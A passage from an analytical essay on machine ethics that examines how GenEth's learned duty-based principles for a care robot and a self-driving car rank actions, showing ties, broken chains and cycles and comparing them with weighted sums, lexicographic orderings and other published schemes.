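Anderson and Anderson also point out that a majority agreed with the principles on every question, and take this to show a consensus. All five ethicists agreed on 17 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers, with at most two on any question, so six questions had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on six of the 28 questions, and the majority on those six depended on the project's own member. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson think a machine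 is less likely to have to decide such cases by itself, because they are so sensitive.

The 88% also combines two kinds of evidence. The principles reproduce the original verdicts on the training cases by construction, so agreement on those cases shows that other ethicists share the verdicts. This matters because the method assumes a consensus, but it doesn't show that the principles generalise. Only the remaining 11 or so questions test that, and just two of them are about driving.

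Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant features more pointedly. Perhaps they could, but I would trust the higher score less, because questions worded around the program's duties steer the ethicist away from anything those duties leave out.

A system no longer needs explicit principles to agree closely with ethicists. BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) reports that ChatGPT o3, a language model that has no list of clauses to apply, gave answers close to those of experienced medical ethicists on a test of judgement in medical situations, and did better than most of the fourth-year medical students who took it. GenEth's advantage over such a model is that one can trace each verdict to a clause, and each clause to the cases that made it necessary.

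### Could weights do the same job?

A much simpler rule would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each differential by its weight and add up the results. If the total is positive, the first action is preferable. Like the Andersons' sum of pleasures, this always gives a complete and transitive ordering, which a list of clauses doesn't guarantee. Anderson and Anderson reject this rule, writing that they formally proved in 2006 that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties.

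One can reconstruct such a proof from the cases behind MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whose patients refuse treatment. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) trained it on four cases, taking the verdicts from the project's ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Trying again to persuade the patient always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. A fully autonomous decision is well informed and free of both outside pressure and inner constraints such as irrational fear.

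| The patient refuses | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a deadly infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
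| Simple surgery to remove a growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

From these the program learned four clauses:

1. autonomy ≥ 3; or
2. harm ≥ −1 and benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1; or
3. harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2; or
4. benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2.

Under the principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The dilemma has 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the clauses determine whether to challenge the refusal in each one. Anderson and colleagues note that the principle supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them.

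Now let *h*, *b* and *a* be weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. To get the four cases right, they would have to satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
-4h - 4b + 3a &> 0 && \text{(antibiotic)}\\
-2b + 2a &> 0 && \text{(virus)}\\
2h + 2b - 2a &> 0 && \text{(chemotherapy)}\\
4b - 2a &> 0 && \text{(surgery)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If we add twice the antibiotic line, twice the virus line, four times the chemotherapy line and the surgery line once, everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 > 0, so no weights, positive or negative, can satisfy all four lines.

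The conflict is mainly between the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases. If two degrees each of harm and benefit outweigh two degrees of autonomy, then four degrees of each should easily outweigh three degrees of autonomy. The ethicists disagree, because they treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, however much is at stake. On the scale, though, such a refusal is only one step above one based on a false rumour.

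The proof is sound, but it depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 instead of 2, the weights 4 for harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy would agree with the learned principle on all 18 cases. In the antibiotic case, the total would be −16 − 8 + 27 = 3, so the doctor should still accept the refusal. GenEth also widens its scales when necessary to fit the verdicts, so the objection that an 8 chosen this way no longer measures anything would apply to GenEth too. A better defence of the clauses is that "autonomy ≥ 3" would still protect the patient's decision if somebody later extended the scale for harm, whereas under the weights a large enough harm would outweigh the 8.

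The driving cases give no reason to prefer clauses at all. With the duties in the order collisions, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, the weights (1, 2, 1, 1, 3) get all six right:

| Case | Weighted total for the better action |
|---|---|
| Clear lane | 2 |
| Drifting | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Hospital | 2 − 2 + 6 = 6 |
| Bale of hay | 1 − 2 + 12 = 11 |
| Far over the limit | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Pedestrian | −2 + 6 = 4 |

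Weights can also match the judgment of the ethicist who wants the car to tolerate mild speeding. The weights above make that case a tie, but (1, 4, 3, 2, 4) gets it and the other six cases right.

Anderson and Anderson also chose inductive logic programming because it suits a field in which agreed cases are scarce and produces rules that people can read. They contrast it with support vector machines, a statistical method that can handle non-linear data but gives almost no explanation for its results, and with decision trees, which in their driving example covered fewer new cases and were harder to understand. Neither comparison is an argument against a plain weighted sum, whose five weights are easy to read. The car could justify taking over from the driver in front of the pedestrian by citing 6 points for preventing harm against 2 for autonomy. But it would lose the link that a learned rule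 provides between a particular clause and the cases behind it.

Weights don't make up for missing cases either. With (1, 2, 1, 1, 3), the car would let the driver bump into the bollard, since taking control totals 1 − 2 − 6 = −7. If the weight for collisions is raised from 1 to 9, the weights still give the right answer in all six training cases, but the total becomes 9 − 2 − 6 = 1, so the car brakes and injures the passenger.

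## Applying the principle: ties, broken chains and cycles

The car's principle has five clauses, and the care robot's has ten. Liao and colleagues print each clause as a row of minimums, one for each duty. "Harm" again stands for the duty to minimise harm.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
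| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Differentials here run from −4 to 4, so a minimum of −4 excludes nothing. Clause 7 therefore puts preventing harm ahead of autonomy, readiness and interaction, however much worse the action is than its rival on those three. It allows the action to be only slightly worse on commitments and good, and no worse on immobility. Clause 5 requires an action to be at least as good as its rival on every duty except readiness, where it can be one degree worse.

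Clause 1 is more surprising, because it means an action that is two degrees better at preventing immobility can be preferable however much worse it is on harm. The ethicist may have been thinking of a patient who has collapsed, but the clause would apply equally to one who is asleep in her chair.

### Sorting the actions in S₁

In S₁ the patient has refused her dose and the robot has not yet warned her. Subtracting the duty vector for seeking a task from the one for warning gives

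$$(0,0,1,-1,0,-1,0) - (0,-1,-1,1,0,0,0) = (0,1,2,-2,0,-1,0).$$

Every value in the differential meets its minimum in clause 7, though the −2 for good only just does. The differential in the other direction is (0, −1, −2, 2, 0, 1, 0). Only clauses 1 and 2 allow a loss on harm, and both require an improvement on immobility, which seeking a task does not provide, so warning is strictly preferred.

The choice between seeking a task and charging is closer. The differential for seeking a task is (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). This satisfies clause 4, under which one degree of good is enough to justify losing up to three degrees of readiness. To be preferred under clause 9, charging would need an advantage of three degrees in readiness, but it has only two.

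The complete order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. These are the comparisons between neighbours:

| Comparison | Differential | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 3, 5 |
| Notify over seek task | (0, 1, 2, −2, 0, −2, 0) | 7 |
| Seek task over charge | (0, −2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Charge over engage | (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Engage over remind | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5, 8 |

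Liao and colleagues attribute the fourth comparison to clauses 5 and 8. In their table, only clause 5 holds, because clause 8 requires an advantage on commitments and both actions score 0 there. The slip doesn't affect the order.

Comparing each action only with its neighbours in the list is not enough to establish a ranking, since the first action might still lose to the fourth. In S₁, all 15 pairs give a strict preference that agrees with the list.

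The same clauses also rank the actions in the table from the Andersons' talk with Berenz, where a dose has just come due and no action affects harm. The order is remind, seek task, charge, engage, warn, notify. With no harm to prevent, clause 7 no longer raises warning and notifying in the order, and they come last because they reduce autonomy. Reminding comes first, and it is also the action that Anderson and colleagues show the robot choosing.

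The third published table, for a low battery, contains a tie between charging and seeking a task. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, exactly three degrees above seeking a task, so it satisfies clause 9, while seeking a task still satisfies clause 4. Liao and colleagues overlook this new comparison when they write that the rules for this situation are the same as for S₁. Warning still comes first, so the oversight doesn't change what the robot would do.

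### The claim that the ordering is transitive

In a 2013 paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson wrote that the relation a principle defines "is transitive" and so "can be used to sort a list". They were more cautious in their 2014 paper, writing that a principle "can be used to define" a transitive relation, which divides the actions into groups of equals and ranks the groups. In 2015 they explained that the robot may then perform any action in the top group.

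This works only if ties carry over (if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C) and strict preferences never form a cycle. The form of a principle guarantees neither condition, and the published clauses violate both, as a few invented actions can show.

**A broken chain.** Suppose three actions score 2, 1 and 0 for readiness and are identical on every other duty. The first satisfies clause 5 against the second because it is better by one degree. The second also satisfies clause 5 against the first, because the clause allows an action to be worse by one degree. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, neither of two actions is preferable when each satisfies a clause against the other, so the first and second actions are tied. The second and third are tied for the same reason. But the third is two degrees worse than the first, which is more than clause 5 allows, and it satisfies no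 other clause against the first. The first is therefore strictly preferred to the third.

These cases are like a row of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives axioms for a class of preferences with this structure and shows that it is substantially equivalent to a theory of utility with just noticeable differences. If we consider only readiness, the robot's principle behaves this way, with a just noticeable difference of two degrees. Such preferences can't form a cycle, because each strict preference is for an action with a higher readiness score.

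The action that scores 2 dominates the one that scores 1, yet the two tie under the principle. The robot could therefore pick the dominated action without violating its principle.

**A cycle.** With more than one duty, strict preferences can run in a circle. Suppose that a patient with a sore hip has been sitting still all afternoon, and the robot can let her rest, suggest that she stretch her arms, or press her to get up and walk. All three actions score 0 for commitments, readiness and interaction. Their other scores might be:

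| | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: let her rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| *b*: suggest stretching | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*: press her to walk | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Resting beats stretching under clause 10, which allows one degree of immobility in exchange for one degree less harm. No clause makes stretching beat resting. Clause 2 comes closest, but it doesn't allow the loss of autonomy. Stretching beats walking in the same way, since the differential is the same. But walking beats resting under clause 1 because it is two degrees better on immobility, and that difference is too large for any clause to make resting beat walking. The preferences therefore form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*.

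Each clause is fairly reasonable by itself, since safety justifies a little immobility but not a lot. The cycle appears because two small amounts of immobility add up to a large one, while the principle is applied to only two actions at a time.

A cycle can also arise from readiness and good alone. Suppose charging scores 2 for readiness and 0 for good, a short errand for the patient scores 0 and 1, and a long errand scores −2 and 2, with no difference on the other duties. Under clause 4, the short errand is preferable to charging and the long errand to the short one, because each gains one degree of good and loses two of readiness. Under clause 9, charging is preferable to the long errand because it scores four degrees higher on readiness. Clause 4 doesn't make the long errand preferable to charging, because it allows a loss of at most three degrees.

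**A tie that more harm does not break.** The third problem is in the driving principle. A driver is keeping to the lane but heading straight for a person in the road, and the car could take control and steer onto an empty verge. Taking control is then worse on lane-keeping and autonomy but better on preventing harm, with a differential of, say, (0, −2, −2, 0, 2). Taking control satisfies "harm ≥ 1" and leaving the driver in control satisfies "lane ≥ 1", so the principle does not favor either action.

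Raising the stakes does not break the tie, because the lane clause sets no limit on harm. A wider swerve that protects the person by two more degrees is strictly preferred to the narrower one, but it still ties with staying in the lane. If the narrower swerve and staying in the lane were truly equal, this improvement would make the wider swerve better than staying. The "tie" is therefore closer to incomparability, and it prevents the principle from dividing the three actions into ranked groups of equals.

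A pair of actions can also satisfy no clause of the robot's principle in either direction, and Liao and colleagues' rule for ties doesn't cover this case. If one action does one degree more good than another but is one degree worse for the patient's autonomy, clause 3 prefers the other action. If it does two degrees more good with the same loss of autonomy, no clause supports either action. Under the published clauses, a gain in good alone never justifies overriding the patient, but when the gain exceeds one degree, no clause favors respecting her choice either.

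### What a sorting routine does with them

Liao and colleagues write that the principle can serve as the comparison function for a sorting routine. Anderson and Anderson wrote GenEth in Common Lisp, and LispWorks' *Function SORT, STABLE-SORT*, a page of the language's reference manual, specifies the requirements for such a function. It must return true only when the first item comes strictly before the second, and two items count as equal when it returns false in both directions. If the comparisons do not fit a total order, the routine still finishes and loses no items, but it may put them in an unpredictable order.

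When two of the robot's actions tie, the principle is true in both directions. Clause 5 even makes it true of an action compared with itself. A programmer can correct this by ranking an action above its rival only if it satisfies a clause and the rival does not. The comparison is then false in both directions for ties, as the routine requires, but it is also false in both directions when no clause applies, so the routine will treat those actions as equal too.

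The correction does not fix the chain or the cycle. A simple routine might take the actions in listed order and move each one up past any neighbour it strictly beats. If the list has the actions with readiness 0, 1 and 2, in that order, the second ties with the first and stays where it is, and the third ties with the second and also stays. The routine never compares the third with the first, so the robot performs the action with readiness 0. If the list had been in the opposite order, the robot would have performed the action with readiness 2.

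For the cycle, the same routine leaves the list *a*, *b*, *c* unchanged, so *a* comes first. It also leaves *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *a*, *b* unchanged. The order in which the programmer typed the list therefore determines whether the patient rests, stretches or walks. Nobody would notice this from watching the robot, because with a fixed list it would make the same choice every time. Its justification would also look sound, because in each of the three lists every action is preferable to the next one down, and a clause supports the preference.

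### How likely is this in the robot?

Anderson and Anderson say the driving principle came from relatively few cases and acknowledge that it leaves out some behaviour one would expect of such a car. The choice about the verge was not among those cases, so it is unsurprising that the principle handles it badly.

Cycles matter for the care robot only if its decision tree ever produces a matrix with one at the top. None of the three published tables contains a cycle, and a short proof narrows down where one could occur. In all three tables, every action scores 0 on interaction and immobility, so clauses 1, 2 and 6, which require an improvement on one of these, never apply. All the other clauses forbid a loss on harm.

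Around a cycle, gains and losses on each duty must cancel out. If no step loses on harm, no step can gain on it either, which rules out clauses 7 and 10. The remaining clauses forbid a loss on commitments, so the same reasoning rules out clause 8, and then clause 3 because of autonomy. This leaves clauses 4, 5 and 9, so the actions in any cycle could differ only in readiness and good.

In each published table, the only three actions that meet this condition are charging, engaging and seeking a task. Charging and seeking a task both beat engaging, so there is no cycle. Clauses 4 and 9 do conflict in the low-battery table, however, and such a conflict could produce a cycle. When the patient has been immobile for a long time, the scores for immobility will presumably differ as well, and the proof no longer applies. The cycles above may never arise in the robot's own matrices, but the principle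 does not rule them out.

### Repairs

Some of these problems arise because the robot sorts the actions when it needs only one. With six actions there are 15 pairs, so it can compare them all and keep each action that no other action strictly beats. In the broken chain, this excludes the action with readiness 0, whatever the order of the list. If the robot also discards dominated actions, it excludes the one with readiness 1. In a cycle, there may be no actions left, but the program can at least detect the problem.

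Common Lisp uses a similar procedure to order classes of objects. LispWorks' *Topological Sorting* describes how it repeatedly removes a class that no other remaining class precedes. If classes remain and each has another before it, the constraints contain a loop. A robot that finds such a loop could call a person instead of returning an arbitrary order.

Adding more cases, the Andersons' own remedy, works well for a fault that someone has found. Anderson and Anderson showed in 2013, with a single duty, that GenEth's first principle can wrongly prefer one of two equal actions. Treating the equal pairs as negative cases raises the minimum from −1 to 1. The broken chain needs a similar correction. If the ethicist enters a case in which the actions differ only by one degree of readiness, the minimum for readiness in clause 5 has to rise from −1 to 0. The three actions then rank 2, 1, 0, and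 the orders in all three published tables stay the same.

The driving tie is harder to remove completely. Adding the case of the person in the road forces the lane clause to include a limit on harm. GenEth raises minimums only as far as the cases require, so a case with a harm differential of 2 can produce the clause "lane ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1". The car now steers onto the verge, but if a swerve would prevent only one degree of harm, the tie remains until somebody enters that case too.

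Cycles are harder for this method to detect, because GenEth looks for contradictions between pairs of cases with the same features. The three verdicts on resting, stretching and walking contradict each other only when taken together, so an ethicist could confirm each one and the program would still find the result complete and consistent. The ethicist also cannot check every possible differential, since there are 9⁷, or 4,782,969, of them if each of the seven duties can take all five values.

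**A scoring function.** Ranking actions by a single number rules out broken chains and cycles. Liao and colleagues think that combining duties is likely to require something nonlinear, but a plain weighted sum is enough for all the rankings they publish. Give commitments a weight of 3, readiness 1, harm 5, good 2 and autonomy 2. The totals are:

| | S₁ | Low battery | Dose just due |
|---|---|---|---|
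| Charge | −6 | −5 | −4 |
| Remind | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Engage | −8 | −9 | −6 |
| Warn | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Notify | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| Seek task | −4 | −4 | −2 |

These weights agree with the ten clauses on all 44 strict preferences in the three tables. The remaining pair is the tie between charging and seeking a task, which the weights break in favour of seeking a task.

Weights cannot match the clauses everywhere, because no set of numbers can reproduce a cycle. For the patient with the sore hip, the totals are 9 − *i* for resting, 2 for stretching and *i* − 5 for walking, where *i* is the weight for immobility. Resting comes first if *i* is below 7, walking comes first if it is above 7, and all three tie at exactly 7. The designer has to give up at least one of the verdicts, and the weights show which.

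The weights also change some verdicts that caused no trouble. Under clause 7, preventing one more degree of harm justifies losing three degrees of autonomy. Under these weights it doesn't, because the action gains 5 and loses 6. The designer could raise the weight for harm, but as with the medical cases behind MedEthEx, some verdicts may not fit any weights.

**Checking every matrix.** The robot has only 1,024 situations, so a program could generate all their matrices from the decision tree and check each for cycles. Comparing every pair in both directions takes 30,720 comparisons. Testing each against ten clauses of seven numbers takes at most about 2.15 million inequalities, which is little work for a computer. The program could also list broken chains, ties at the top and pairs without a verdict. The ethicist would then have to examine only the faults that the robot could meet.

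For this robot, that is the best repair. It keeps the ethicist's verdicts, and if it finds no cycles, the robot cannot encounter one. The designer has to repeat it whenever the tree or the principle changes, and each new perception doubles the number of situations to check. It would not work the same way for a robot whose scores varied continuously with its sensor readings, because there would be no finite list of matrices to check. Such a robot would need either a scoring function or a separate proof that its principle cannot produce a cycle.

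## Other rules for turning duties into an ordering

GenEth infers its clauses from an ethicist's verdicts. A designer can instead write down a rule for combining duties and accept the verdicts that follow. Such rules are usually short, and most cannot produce a cycle. The figures below come from the action matrix for S₁, where the patient has refused her dose and the robot has not yet warned her.

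| | Dominated by | Sum of scores | Duties violated | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | – | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Remind | Charge, engage, seek task | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Engage | Charge, seek task | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Warn | – | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Notify | Warn | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Seek task | – | −1 | 2 | −1 |

### Dominance, sums and worst scores

The least controversial rule is to discard dominated actions. This rule does not specify which duties matter more, so it provides no way to choose among the three actions that remain in S₁ (charging, warning and seeking a task).

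Liao and colleagues use a different filter when they represent the robot's choice as a set of arguments. If at least one action satisfies some duty, they drop every action that satisfies none. In S₁ this removes reminding and engaging, which other actions dominate anyway. The filter would also remove a hypothetical seventh action, waiting quietly, that scores 0 on every duty. Yet nothing in the table dominates waiting quietly, and the robot's ten clauses would rank it third, behind warning and notifying.

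An equal-weight sum adds up each action's scores. Charging, warning and seeking a task tie at −1, and waiting quietly would beat them all with 0. The sum is a crude version of Ross's balance of rightness over wrongness, since one step on any duty counts the same as one step on any other. It also depends on how the designer has divided up the duties. If someone split "minimise harm" into "minimise pain" and "minimise injury", and every action kept its old harm score on both, the tie would break even though nothing about the patient had changed. Warning would rise to 0, while charging and seeking a task would fall to −2.

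*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) includes a cautious rule that forbids an action if its worst consequence is worse than that of some alternative. Applied to the duty scores in S₁, the rule forbids only notifying. It permits reminding, even though three other actions dominate reminding.

Berreby and colleagues applied eight rules to one medical case. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three experimental treatments for a severe disease. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the patients who died. Counting 1 for each cure and −1 for each death, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma.

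The rule that permits only the highest total selects Gamma. The least-bad rule selects Alpha, which has the fewest deaths. The doctrine of double effect selects Beta. It forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one and requires the good effects to be at least as great as the bad. A plain prohibition on killing rules out all three treatments, leaving the doctor no permitted option.

They then changed the definition of good from helping patients to respecting their right to life. Under the new definition, an event that involves people without violating this right is good, so patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged now count in its favour. The numbers of cures and deaths stay the same, but the totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so the highest-total rule now picks Alpha instead of Gamma.

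### Ranking the duties themselves

A *lexicographic ordering* ranks two actions by the most important duty and moves to the next duty only if they tie, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letters of two words only if the first letters match. The designer has to rank the duties but does not have to assign them weights. The ordering is always complete and transitive, and if one action dominates another, it is never ranked lower.

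In S₁ the ranking of the duties decides the case:

| Order of duties | Action that comes first |
|---|---|
| Harm first | Warn |
| Readiness first | Charge |
| Good first | Seek task |
| Autonomy, then harm, then good | Seek task |
| Autonomy, then readiness | Charge |

When harm comes first, warning and notifying tie for best, and warning wins once autonomy is compared. Putting autonomy first eliminates both actions. The other four tie on harm, so the choice among them depends on whichever of good and readiness comes next.

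Seven duties can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Interaction and immobility make no difference in S₁, and commitments only count against reminding, which cannot rank first in any order. The top-ranked action therefore depends only on the order of the other four duties: harm, readiness, good and autonomy. Warning ranks first in the 1,260 orders that put harm ahead of the other three. Charging and seeking a task rank first in 1,890 each.

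One of these orders, which puts harm first, followed by commitments, good, autonomy and readiness, agrees very closely with the Andersons' robot. It gives the same complete ranking for S₁ as the ten clauses. It also gives the same ranking for the low-battery situation, except that seeking a task beats charging instead of tying with it. When a dose has just come due and no action affects harm, reminding comes first, as it should.

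Liao and colleagues say that the robot needs its principle because the duties do not necessarily form a weighted hierarchy. The cycle for the patient with the sore hip shows this, though the published tables hardly do. Clause 10 puts harm ahead of immobility, but clause 1 does the reverse when two degrees of immobility are at stake, so no fixed ranking of the two duties can match both clauses. The robot lets her rest when harm comes first and presses her to walk when immobility does.

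On a fixed scale, a lexicographic ordering is also a weighted sum. Each duty takes five values, so one can treat an action's scores as digits in base 5. With weights of 625 for harm, 125 for commitments, 25 for good, 5 for autonomy and 1 for readiness, the largest possible difference on the last four duties is

$$4 \times (125 + 25 + 5 + 1) = 624,$$

which is just too small to make up for one step on harm. Warning then totals 595, notifying 590, seeking a task −601, charging −649, engaging −651 and reminding −776.

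With these weights, the smallest gain on the first duty outweighs any effect on the duties below it, which is hard to accept. With autonomy first, the robot would leave to look for another task even if the refused drug were keeping the patient alive. With harm first, it would notify the overseer about a trivial discomfort if no gentler action would prevent it. A strict ranking also cannot express Ross's view that a large enough benefit can outweigh a harm.

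A ranking has the advantage of not requiring anyone to compare a step of harm with a step of autonomy. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining rankings suggests that someone who thinks no common scale exists may have few alternatives to it.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

Some designers rank only what can go wrong. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that chooses the most ethical plan available. They had applied the idea to unmanned aircraft in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. It gets new ones from a route planner only when it has no plan or its plan is not working. The planner labels each new plan with the *ethical concerns* it might violate, such as not colliding with people.

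Dennis states a rule for comparing two plans that considers only the concerns that one plan violates and the other does not. The plan that violates the most serious of these concerns is worse. If each plan's most serious violation is equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

Suppose the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. The ranks run from 1, the least serious concern, to 4:

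| Plan | Concerns it may violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Go straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. Going straight on violates only one concern, but it is the worst one. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with power lines, in a field with people, or on an empty road. It chooses the road. Landing on the road or among the power lines involves damage to critical infrastructure, but landing among the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft.

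The moral judgment here lies entirely in the ranking, so the ranking must be correct. The program listing for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in reverse order. Under the paper's definition, an aircraft using those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

The rule ignores how badly a plan violates a concern. In S₁, with harm as the worst concern, warning and notifying rank above all other actions because only they do not violate it. Both violate the duties to do good and to respect autonomy, so the rule cannot rank one above the other, and the robot might call the overseer without warning the patient first. One remedy is to split autonomy into two concerns, "interferes with her decision" and "interferes seriously". Notifying violates both and warning violates only the first, so warning ranks higher. Doing this for every duty would recreate the scale from −2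 to 2 as a set of yes-or-no questions.

If every concern has its own rank, the plan order cannot cycle. One can give the concerns the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the least serious up, and the better plan is always the one with the lower total. But the papers also allow equal ranks. In a scenario with an intruding aircraft, breaking the rule to turn right and breaking the rule about flying below 500 feet are equally serious. Dennis's version of the rule can then go in a circle. Suppose that damaging a power line, a phone mast or a road is equally serious, and that there are three equally minor concerns:

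- *Plan A* damages the power line and violates all three minor concerns.
- *Plan B* damages the power line and the phone mast.
- *Plan C* damages the road and violates two of the minor concerns.

Plan A is better than plan B because both damage the power line, but only B also damages the mast. Plan B is better than plan C because each does serious damage that the other does not, and B has fewer violations, two to C's three. Plan C is better than plan A for the same reason, with three violations to A's four.

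*Formal Raising* (2026) avoids this by counting violations separately at each priority level. If $V_\Pi(a)$ is the number of properties at level Π that action *a* violates, and Π* is the highest level at which two actions differ, then

$$a \text{ is better than } b \iff V_{\Pi^*}(a) < V_{\Pi^*}(b).$$

This is a lexicographic ordering of the counts, so it is transitive. Plan B comes last because it has two serious violations, while A and C have one each. C ranks above A because it has two minor violations and A has three. The specification lists no exceptions for particular actions. Lying to protect a life, for example, is allowed because protecting life ranks above truthfulness.

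### Where the robot's own goals belong

The aircraft's concerns are all reasons against a plan, but a robot usually also has a job to do, and the designer must decide where that job ranks. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give a planning agent several sets of values in order of priority. Each value is a statement about the whole course of a plan, such as "nothing dangerous ever happens", and a plan either satisfies it or does not.

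Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare plans, both starting from the highest set in which the plans differ. One plan is better by *inclusion* if it satisfies everything in the set that the other satisfies and something more. It is better by *count* if it satisfies more of the values in the set. The two rules give different results in S₁ if all seven duties go into one set and an action satisfies a duty unless its score is negative. Charging, warning and seeking a task each violate two duties, but never the same two, so they are incomparable by inclusion and tie by count. Notifying violates the same two duties as warning, so those two tie under both rules. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less suited to values that people satisfy by degree.

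Their main innovation is a number called the agent's *degree of morality*, which determines where the agent's own goals come in the ranking. The lower the number, the higher the goals rank. In their example, a robot carrying blood through a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. The robot's first value is avoiding danger and its second is avoiding annoyance. Its goals are to reach its destination and to avoid delay.

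| Degree of morality | Ranking | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Goals, danger, annoyance | Horn | Horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest a degree of 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation and would not allow this robot a degree of 1. The name is slightly misleading, because a patient's need for blood during surgery is a moral reason to hurry. A robot that sounds its horn for the patient's sake is no less moral than one that waits. It would be clearer to list "the patient gets blood in time" among the values and leave "goals" for what the robot's owner merely wants.

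The ranking makes choices easy to explain, since one value or set of values always decides between two plans, but the best plan can still be hard to find. Grandi and colleagues prove that a computer can compare two given plans in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. But deciding whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. The care robot avoids this difficulty because it has only six actions to compare.

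### Ranking principles instead of duties

An agent can also rank whole moral theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), an agent that ranks utilitarianism above an absolute ban on stealing prefers the plan with the most utility, and an agent with the opposite ranking prefers the plan without theft. Theories can share a rank, and the agent then needs another way to decide between them.

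Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, do something similar with a list of ethical principles, each of which either permits an action or does not. In their example, a man is hiding in someone's house from a would-be murderer, who comes to the door and asks where he is. The householder can lie, tell the truth or refuse to answer. The first principle, the doctrine of double effect, permits telling the truth and refusing to answer. The second forbids breaking any moral rule, which leaves only refusing.

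Refusing satisfies all three of the householder's principles, so it would win in any order and this example does not really test the ranking. In a second example, the order does matter. Robin Hood has no action that is both moral and desired, so nothing satisfies his top principle. His second principle approves only of giving money to Paul, who is poor. His third approves of stealing from the rich and of courting Marian, both of which he wants to do. If the second and third principles were reversed, he would rob Prince John or court Marian instead of giving money to Paul.

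### Reasons whose priorities change

In all these models somebody fixes the ranking in advance. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe an agent that can learn the ranking from criticism. They use the philosopher John Horty's logic of *defaults*, rules that hold unless something overrides them. A default links a reason to an action, and some defaults have priority over others.

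Their agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The example uses two defaults:

- δ₁: if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- δ₂: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

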